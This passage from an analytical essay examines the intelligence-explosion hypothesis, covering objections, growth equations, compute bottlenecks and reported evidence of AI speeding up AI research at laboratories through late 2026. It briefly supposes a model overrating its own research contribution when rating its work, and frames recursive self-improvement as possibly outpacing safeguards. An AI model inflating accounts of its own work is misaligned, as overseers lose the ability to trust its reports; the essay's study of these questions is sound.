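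This evidence all comes from one lineage, and evolution rewarded surviving offspring, not skill at designing minds. Part of the human lead over chimpanzees also comes from accumulated knowledge, which no individual brain produced. The largest gap is that the fossils end at the human level. To go further, Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows a reason why intelligence should become sharply harder to improve just above that level. This is a fair argument for expecting some easy progress beyond it, but it doesn't show how much, so it supports the weak version more than the strong one.

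### Five reasons for doubt

#### The burden of proof

Thorstad begins with the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and by "extraordinary" he means initially improbable. The strong version's prediction of sustained growth is among the most improbable claims about growth. It therefore needs more support than a showing that such growth is physically possible or that nothing rules it out.

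One reply is that economic growth has sped up sharply before. *Can Intelligence Explode?* cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the agricultural era and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Another speedup as large as the last would cut the doubling time to three months. These figures make a further acceleration less outlandish, but they include only two speedups, and neither made individual people orders of magnitude more intelligent.

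This objection strikes the strong version hard, and it touches the weak version in proportion to the size of the burst.

#### Ideas that get harder to find

Research often gets harder over time because the easier discoveries are made first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States, and by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that AI researchers will face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems that remain and not from who is working on them.

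He is probably right that ideas get harder to find, but an intelligence explosion would also change who is looking for them. His own example shows how much this could matter. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips rose 18-fold, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times, an increase of over a millionfold. The researchers' own brains got no faster. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, their combined speed might have grown far more than the difficulty did. Yudkowsky calls this "folding in" the curve. He doesn't put much weight on the hardware case, because he expects better algorithms to matter more, but it shows that falling research productivity alone doesn't settle the outcome, which depends on whether researchers' ability rises faster than the difficulty of their research. Economists have produced estimates of this.

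As Thorstad's own concession about short hops implies, harder ideas threaten the strong version much more than the weak one.

#### Bottlenecks

The slowest parts of a process limit how much it can speed up. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. If nine-tenths of a process can become faster without limit and the remaining tenth can't, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster, because a ten-hour job still needs an hour for the part that can't speed up. For hardware, the slow parts include mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, which nobody expects to become thousands of times quicker overnight.

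An intelligent system can look for ways around an obstacle, though. Yudkowsky points out that a pile of uranium bricks won't try to push out a neutron-absorbing rod, whereas a company or a machine pursuing a goal will try to get past whatever blocks it. A laboratory that can't get more chips can look for algorithms that need fewer. This fails when the laboratory lacks something that cleverness can't replace, which may include computing power for experiments.

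A tenfold limit on the speed of AI research would rule out the strong version, in which growth accelerates without end, but it would still allow ten years of progress in one year, which is enough for the weak version. The weak version is in doubt only if a large share of the research can't be sped up. If that share is half, speeding up the rest can at most double the overall pace, and existing safeguards might cope with that.

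#### Physical limits

Engineers now build transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Smaller ones are harder to make and run into quantum effects, and packing more of them together produces heat that the chip can't shed. New chip factories cost billions of dollars each. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet similar limits eventually.

Advocates mostly agree that growth must eventually stop. Chalmers accepted that the laws of physics rule out infinite growth and that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource. But he thought human brains were probably nowhere near the physical maximum, and he expected foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+. *Can Intelligence Explode?* adds that today's computers are so far below the physical limits that converting the planet into the best possible computers would produce a vastly different world, even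 without a true singularity.

Distant limits rule out only an explosion to infinity, which the strong version doesn't require. Nearer limits, such as the price of factories and electricity, could stop the explosion in the strong version much earlier. They matter to the weak version only if they take hold almost immediately, and a loop that improves software on existing machines avoids most of them.

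#### Intelligence that lags behind hardware

The last objection has the most data behind it. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares computing power with performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each case, performance rose by a roughly equal step each time computing power grew by the same factor.

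| Field | Gain that goes with ten times the computing power |
|---|---|
| Chess | 242 points on the Elo rating scale |
| Go | 246 Elo points |
| Weather | Three-day forecasts better by a third of a degree |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells |

Computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation in performance. Thorstad concludes that exponential growth in computing brings linear growth in ability at best, so exponential growth in ability would need computing to grow faster than exponentially. He also notes that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. At the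 rate Thompson and colleagues found for chess, 33 million times the computing power adds about 1,800 Elo points, roughly the difference between a casual player and a world champion.

How bad this looks depends partly on the scale. A 400-point Elo advantage means odds of ten to one of winning, so a program that gains 242 points has odds of about four to one of beating its old version. Two such gains make the odds about sixteen to one, because equal Elo gains multiply the odds by the same factor. Other scales have a ceiling. A protein score can't exceed 100, so it couldn't grow exponentially for long even if the program's intelligence did. Chalmers had warned that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Thorstad replies that advocates may choose their own measure, but he reasonably asks them to show that ability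 grows exponentially on it and that it tracks the power to design better AI.

The other reply is that better hardware isn't the only way to improve. Yudkowsky notes that von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person, though his brain was not even twice as large. According to Thompson and colleagues, a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him a few years later. This is somewhat at odds with their estimate that computing power explains 88 per cent of the variation in chess performance, but faster machines and better programs arrived over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate.

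The objection applies directly to the strong version, because increasing ability by orders of magnitude could take an astronomical amount of computing. It affects the weak version less than it seems to. Over the past ten years, gains in ability were also small relative to the growth in computing and algorithms, so a year that packed in ten years of that growth would also bring ten years' gains in ability, however one measures them. These low returns would still weaken the self-improvement loop, since each round would add less research ability than its inputs suggest, and the burst of progress might end early.

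### Faster minds and better minds

Several of these objections concern how good a mind can become, but a mind can also become faster, and Chalmers treats a speed explosion as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own time to design a successor that runs twice as fast. The first successor takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. If each successor were also 10 per cent more intelligent, speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level within that time, except that physical limits would stop this well before then.

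Chalmers also falls back on speed in case minds can't get much better. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He says it would be many levels beyond a human, even if a human could have had each of its thoughts.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter is more careful about the benefits of speed. If a mind runs faster while its surroundings don't, it can think longer about each observation and should decide better. It also receives less new information for each hour of its own thinking, and there may be a limit to what it can learn from limited information by thinking. A physicist who thinks a thousand times faster than her colleagues has to wait a thousand of her own days for the result of a one-day experiment. The bottleneck objection would therefore apply to a speed explosion in fields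 that depend on such experiments, but it might not apply in mathematics and much of software. Speed alone can thus produce the burst in the weak version, but it can do so in the strong version only if speed counts as ability.

Hutter also asks whether intelligence has an upper bound. It clearly would in a world that consisted only of noughts and crosses, where a child can learn to play perfectly and never lose, and more computing couldn't improve on that. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take so much computing that players can only get closer to it. For the world in general, Hutter measures intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, on a scale from zero to one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run in full, is at the top of the scale. Intelligence measured this way can't explode, because no agent can score above one.

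If *I* is a program's score, with one as the maximum, it can be rescaled as 1/(1 − *I*), which goes to infinity as *I* approaches one. Hutter does not think this rescaling would create a real explosion. A chess program at 0.999 is still only slightly worse than a perfect one. However, tiny differences near the top might decide who wins every contest, as split seconds do in a sprint.

The hypothesis depends on where humans stand on the scale. Hutter doubts that they are near the top and knows of no good argument that they are, but he can't rule it out. If they are, machines could be faster and more numerous than people but not incomprehensibly more intelligent, and the strong version, as Good and Chalmers intended it, would fail. The weak version would be much less affected, because it doesn't require minds far beyond the human level.

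## When a feedback loop becomes an explosion

Economists have long modelled how research effort and the growing difficulty of research affect progress, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion borrow their equations. The simplest is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A measures how capable or efficient an AI system is, dA/dt is how fast A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The returns exponent r determines how much a gain in A speeds up further gains.

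| r | Doubling A multiplies the speed of progress by | Growth of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Linear |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | Quadratic, like the square of time |
| 1 | 2 | Exponential |
| 2 | 4 | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date |

At r = 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so each doubling takes as long as the last. When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before. The times then add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2. A therefore passes every finite level before a certain date, which is the model's finite-time singularity.

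Toby Ord, the Oxford researcher who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity. The equation can still be useful if it fits until growth flattens into an S-curve. If the quantity levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, the equation could be right for only a few years and still cover most of the rise.

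### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The exponent r combines two effects that pull in opposite directions. The economist Charles Jones separated them in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number multiplies the rate by only about 1.5, because some researchers repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.

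The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so it quantifies one of Thorstad's objections. If β is zero, a fixed staff produces the same percentage growth forever. If β is 0.5, that growth rate falls by 29 per cent each time A doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, growth is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the long exponential rise of technology to population growth, which kept supplying more researchers. But people take decades to raise and train, while a program can be copied in moments. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey of growth models by Anders Sandberg, who concluded that extremely rapid growth is likely if "mental capital", in humans or in machines, becomes cheap to copy.

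To put this into Jones's equation, suppose AI does all the research. The amount of research labour is then

L = C × A

where C is the computing power devoted to research and A is the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into work. If a discovery halves the computation that an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

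If C stays constant, this is the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ is greater than β, that is, when the extra researchers speed up progress more than the harder ideas slow it down.

Other papers use r for the ratio λ/β. The exponent and the ratio both exceed 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but their values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 1.4 and the ratio is 3. From here on, r means the exponent.

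The equation describes what Ord calls an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, because the number of researchers grows while their quality stays the same. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making each researcher more intelligent. This holds only if AI does all the research. If people still have to do part of it, L does not double when A does.

We can't observe λ and β directly, but we can roughly estimate their ratio from past progress. When A grows at a steady percentage rate while research effort also grows, the extra effort must be just offsetting the extra difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips doubled about four times and the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times, which puts the ratio at about 5, far above the threshold. This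 estimate is generous because it attributes all of the gains to research, though they also required increasingly expensive factories.

In *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the research organisation Epoch AI applied Jones's equation to software, which matters more for a fast loop. It is again hard to separate researchers' contribution from that of everything else that grew at the same time, above all the computing power available for experiments.

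### Ten doublings with different values of beta

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.1 and this factor is about 0.93, so the doublings take 6 months, 5.6 months, 5.2 months and so on. Ten doublings multiply A by 1,024.

| β | r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Finite-time singularity |
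|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 121 months | None |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | The same | 60 months | None |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 45 months | After 90 months |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 24% shorter | 23 months | After 25 months |

A curve with a mathematical singularity can look like ordinary exponential growth for years. With β at 0.5, A grows 4.2-fold in the first year, compared with 4-fold for plain exponential growth. After two years it has grown 23-fold, compared with 16-fold. Anyone measuring AI progress with a realistic margin of error could easily mistake one curve for the other, although the first goes to infinity five and a half years later. The first ten doublings take half of the total time to the singularity, and each further ten take half of the time that remains.

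Whether β is 0.5 or 0.6 determines whether the model contains a singularity, but the first ten doublings take 60 months at 0.5 and 45 months at 0.6. Either way, efficiency rises about a thousandfold, which is a great deal of progress. Which side of the threshold β falls on matters mainly for predicting what happens after that.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. His counterexample is

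dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises very slowly as A increases. The logarithm of A therefore grows exponentially over time. If A goes from 10 to 100 in the first year, it reaches 10,000 in the second and 100 million in the third. A eventually outgrows every exponential curve but remains finite at every date.

The two kinds of growth differ in whether A takes a finite time to grow from its starting level to infinity. If dA/dt = f(A), that time is the integral of 1/f(A) over this range. The integral is finite for f(A) = A², so there is a singularity, but it is infinite for f(A) = A log A.

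Such growth could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose, because they could use one another's results. If each researcher's contribution is proportional to the logarithm of their number, A, the total contribution is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Such growth needs unusually favourable conditions, though, and Ord notes that a little duplicated work or a slight rise in difficulty would easily prevent it.

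Growth can be extreme without a singularity. Suppose some measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this pattern to show that a rising growth rate does not necessarily produce a singularity. If the pattern continued, the measure would be about 310 times its starting value after one year, but it would still be finite at every date.

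The choice of what A measures can also create or remove a singularity. If a machine makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between them goes to infinity on the day it becomes perfectly reliable, while its score simply reaches 100 per cent. Taking a logarithm does not have this effect, because if efficiency goes to infinity at some date, so does its logarithm. The weak returns to computing power in chess and other fields would therefore not by themselves remove a singularity from the model. But the singularity would matter much less in practice, since no real process reaches infinity, and a thousandfold gain in efficiency might bring only ten equal steps in ability.

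### How long one round takes

In these equations, every improvement speeds up research immediately. But a laboratory has to train a new model, test it and put it to work before the next round can start. Including this delay, called the generation time, changes the mathematics more than any plausible adjustment to λ or β.

Suppose A starts at 2 and each round adds the square of A, with one round every six months. A continuous equation with the same growth rule, r = 2, reaches infinity after three months. If A instead grows in separate rounds, it is 6 after six months, 42 after a year, 1,806 after eighteen months and about 3.3 million after two years. This growth is very fast, but it has no singularity, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount.

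*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* turns this into a theorem. A singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total finite.

If the first round takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into five years. Adding a single point to A in each round would then be enough for a singularity. If the rounds instead take 6 months, 3 months, 2 months, 1.5 months and so on (six months divided by the number of the round), the total time grows without limit. No amount of growth per round could then produce a singularity, even though more than 12,000 rounds would fit into the first five years.

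A falling doubling time does not show that the first condition holds. If every round takes six months but the gains get larger and larger, the doubling time goes to zero while the generation time stays at six months. The worked example also depends on generation time. With β at 0.5, the twentieth doubling takes only seven weeks, so the curve keeps its shape only if improvements feed back into research well within that time.

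Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can already rewrite a model's "scaffold", the software that gives the model tools and instructions, in seconds. But improving the scaffold soon stops helping if the model stays the same. Designing better pretraining, the main stage in which a language model learns from text, takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Faster researchers might shorten all of these steps without removing the minimum time each one needs.

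A minimum generation time would still leave room for a great deal of growth. Ord describes a sequence that he finds plausible:

1. Human research produces exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls towards machine speed, and growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth continues as a much steeper exponential.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

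If the minimum generation time were one week and each round improved A by 10 per cent, A would grow about 140-fold in a year during the third stage. An observer in the second stage could not infer this minimum or the height of the ceiling from the growth so far. Ord concludes that measured returns above the threshold are some evidence for an explosion, but that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out a singularity. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

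### Whether copies count as more researchers

In Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's growth model in *Rebooting the Singularity*, the number of AI researchers rises by default in proportion to effective computing power. The exponent γ (gamma) sets this relationship. Doubling effective computing power doubles the research labour if γ is 1 and adds less if γ is lower.

In Jones's equation, γ changes the returns exponent to 1 + γλ − β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth is faster than exponential only if γ is above 0.83. If γ is slightly lower, at 0.8, the exponent is 0.98 and there is no singularity.

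One critic of the model argued in an online discussion that γ is likely to be lower because two copies of an AI system are identical, whereas two human researchers bring different training and ideas. The critic added that doubling the time a language model spends thinking does not double the quality of its answers. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies would work on different tasks in parallel, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison.

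He also imagined a machine that duplicates Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Her copies would start with the same knowledge, but they could retrain and develop new ideas. A laboratory that hired ordinary engineers instead would have to accept weaker candidates as it hired more of them. The critic granted that a few copies of Ava might add output in proportion to their number, but expected a company made up only of Avas to share all her blind spots.

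Kirk-Giannini's reply is convincing for a small number of copies but weaker for the thousands or millions that an explosion would involve. The problem of shared blind spots also overlaps with λ, which already reduces the value of extra researchers because they duplicate work. Economists estimate λ from humans, who differ from one another, so λ could be lower for identical programs. A company could counter this by training its AI researchers in different ways, at some extra cost.

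### Several fields improving one another

A software feedback loop that is too weak to cause an explosion alone might still contribute to one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of research sectors in which progress in one raises the productivity of research in others. For example, AI software helps design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. A second loop passes through the economy, as higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

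A network of two fields can explode even if neither field would alone. In a simplified case, AI does all the research on both software and chips, and both become more efficient at the same pace. λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, the values at which ten doublings took 121 months. Each doubling in both fields quadruples the number of AI researchers, so λ enters the exponent twice and r becomes 1 + 1.2 − 0.8 = 1.4. With a first doubling of six months, ten doublings in each field take only 23 months.

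In a simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI automates all software research but only 5 per cent of research elsewhere, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. This suggests that AI would not have to take over most of science and industry first. The six years are counted from when that level of automation is in place, not from today. The result depends on the estimated returns in each sector and on how freely gains spread between them.

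Chips show why the date may be too early. A better design doesn't help AI research until a factory has made the chips and a company has installed them. Even if the model's feedback loops are strong enough for explosive growth, the real ones could take years to complete. That would rule out a singularity under Ord's theorem and delay even ordinary acceleration.

### When computing power is the bottleneck

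AIs that do research need computing power both to think and to run experiments. If their number rises a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of them may be waiting for results. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose computing becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages. If a cost-conscious laboratory responds by raising its ratio of computing power to researchers by 2 per cent, σ is 2, and if it raises the ratio by only half a per cent, σ is 0.5.

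*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts this into a version of Jones's equation, replacing L with "effective research effort", which combines research compute and cognitive labour with a constant σ. The figures below follow from that formula if both inputs have equal weight and research compute stays fixed.

| σ | Effective effort with 100 times the researchers | With 10,000 times the researchers |
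|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise effort only up to a limit. In the first row, effort can at most double, and with λ at 0.6, progress can become at most 1.5 times as fast. The limit is higher if computing power has less weight. With a weight of one tenth, effort could rise up to tenfold and the pace of progress up to fourfold.

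The value of σ also changes the condition for an explosion when computing power is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the same as before: λ must be greater than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by the weight of labour must be greater than β. With equal weights and λ = 0.6, this means a β below 0.3.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find as research advances.

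The last condition is so demanding that a σ below 1 practically rules out an explosion driven by software alone. An explosion could still happen if AI also increases the supply of chips, because computing power is then no longer fixed.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from wages, computing costs and the amounts of both inputs at leading AI companies, and got conflicting results. When they counted all research compute alike, researchers and computing power appeared to be good substitutes, with σ well above 1. When they counted compute by how many experiments it could run at the scale of the largest current models, their estimate of σ was close to zero, which would suggest that more researchers would hardly help.

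The two results conflict because the largest models have grown so much. Suppose a laboratory has 100 times as much computing power as it had a few years ago, but training a leading model also takes 100 times as much. By the first count, each researcher has far more computing power, and the laboratory seems to have replaced people with machines as machines became cheaper. By the second count, the laboratory can run no more full-size experiments than before. The first count is the better guide if discoveries made on small models usually carry over to large ones, while the second is better if those discoveries often fail at full size.

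The method has other weaknesses. It assumes that companies hire researchers and buy chips in the most productive proportions, which they may be unable to do when chips or good researchers are scarce. It also relies on human researchers, whose numbers never rose a thousandfold while computing power stayed fixed. In reply to comments, Whitfill acknowledged that the model treats research labour as uniform in skill and speed. More intelligent researchers might choose better experiments and learn more from each one, which would ease the bottleneck in a way that adding average researchers cannot.

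### The values each version needs

The strong version requires λ, or γλ if copies add less than new researchers would, to stay above β through many doublings. For software alone to drive the explosion, σ must also be above 1, or equal to 1 with a low enough β. If σ is lower, the supply of computing power has to grow as part of the loop. The generation time must keep falling for much of the rise, but it need not reach zero, because the strong version does not require a finite-time singularity.

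The strong version also requires that gains in efficiency make AI more capable. Ord points out that much recent progress came from training on tasks with answers that a computer can check, so even unlimited effective computing power might leave AI weak at tasks without such answers. In that case, the strong version would be false even if every parameter had the right value.

The weak version can hold even if λ does not exceed β, provided effective research effort jumps enough when AI takes over the work. With λ at 0.6, about 46 times the effort makes research ten times as fast. Even at β = 0.8, where growth is slower than exponential, that speedup would cut the time for ten doublings from 121 months to 12. Steady exponential growth with a six-month doubling time would take five years to get as far. Progress would slow down after this burst.

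Limited computing power is therefore a more serious problem for the weak version than ideas becoming harder to find. If σ is 1 and labour and computing power have equal weight, the same tenfold speed-up takes more than 2,000 times the research labour, which might still be possible with cheap copies. If σ is 0.5, a tenfold speed-up is impossible without more computing power, and progress could speed up by at most 50%.

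## What AI progress up to late 2026 shows about a sudden takeoff

Both versions of the singularity hypothesis predict that AI progress will speed up, mostly because of AI labour. New generations of models should then arrive at shorter intervals or bring larger gains. Only the strong version predicts that the rate of progress will keep rising for long, even if staff and computing power grow no faster than before. A jump above the trend would point to a discontinuous takeoff if AI caused it.

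Rapid AI progress alone is not evidence of a feedback loop, because the inputs to AI research have also been growing fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of this growth. Staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and the computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

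### How long a task AI can finish

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, produces the best-known series. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes, or fail at it after a day.

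Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. If a model succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people one hour, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour.

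*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

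That is a large acceleration, but it began before AI was much help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues note that estimates from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI helped with engineering tasks, and one influential study found that AI slowed engineers down. Horizons could also curve upwards without a feedback loop. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect this, because a system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks should also manage several months. He found no break in the trend in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend line for the 50% horizon and about on the line for the 80% horizon.

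The series becomes much less useful after that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, as "at least" 16 hours, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable. To find the point where a model fails half the time, testers need plenty of tasks that it fails, which now means tasks that take an expert several days. If a model succeeds at nearly everything in the set, its true horizon could be 20 hours or 200. The series therefore can't confirm or rule out an acceleration in the period when AI began to do a substantial share of AI research.

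### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, so it can keep rising after any single test becomes too easy. By Epoch AI's estimates, the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. It has stayed close to that pace since, so the public record shows that progress sped up once, with no sign yet that it is continuing to accelerate.

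Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted several curves to each measure, including a straight line and a hyperbola, and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which came from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A lasting speedup from a better training method is real, but it is little evidence of whether AI is improving AI. Even if a hyperbola fits best, that is weak evidence for the strong version, because a single change of slope can look like the start of a hyperbola.

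Both series mostly cover public models. Companies may use stronger models internally for months before releasing them, and a feedback loop would appear in those models first.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, uses a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

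Anthropic compiled the index from internal messages and documents and used its own models to rate the work, so a model that overrates its own contribution would inflate the result. Even an accurate share would not measure how much faster research had become. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come from work that people and AI do together, or from experiments that nobody would have run without cheap AI labour.

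Figures published with the index are relevant to the safety side of the weak version. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the AI-driven portion. The higher share in the AI-driven portion gives some support to the hope that AI will speed up safety research too. But most of the computing power still went to other work, which is consistent with self-improvement tending to increase risks faster than safeguards.

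OpenAI announced in September that, by its own assessment, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. In July it had reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become far more valuable to the research. They are probably right, though the share could still be small if it started close to zero.

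People who use AI at work report large gains. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own productivity at 1.4 to 2 times what it would be without AI. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about four times with Mythos Preview and, by October 2026, about twelve times with the company's best internal model. In May, METR (2026) had criticised one of Anthropic's staff surveys for its small sample and its framing, and warned that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even a researcher who writes code twelve times as fast may also have to wait just as long for experiments to run.

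Cunningham and colleagues describe a test of research judgement that is better evidence than any of these surveys. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions with those of its models. Models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. Sceptics expect choosing what to try next to be among the last parts of research that AI takes over. The comparison is again the company's own, and it covers single decisions, not whole projects.

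### An outside look at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment for the work.

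METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the main measure, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

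The assessment also covers the cause of the acceleration, which public benchmarks can't show. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If the pace doubled and AI supplied that share of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. Staff said the gains came mainly from people working with AI, and fully autonomous contributions were still minor.

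If the growth of training compute did not speed up, a doubling in the pace at which index scores rise is a bigger change than it sounds. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods triple what each unit can do, which is in line with the older estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected. Effective computing power then grows 13.5-fold a year. If index scores rise with the logarithm of effective computing power, doubling their pace requires that power to grow by 13.5 squared, or about 180-fold, a year. Training compute still supplies a factor of 4.5, so better methods would have to supply a factor of about 40 instead of 3. Either AI has sped up the search for better methods by much more than a factor of two, or the index exaggerates the progress.

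METR thought that the index might exaggerate, because it measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. It also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thought that last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case the speed-up is smaller than it looks, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

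#### Jumps and shorter intervals

Unreleased models are also evidence about whether progress has jumped. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who looked only at public models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He argues that the internal models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. If he is right, the acceleration is continuous, as most of the arguments about self-improvement imply.

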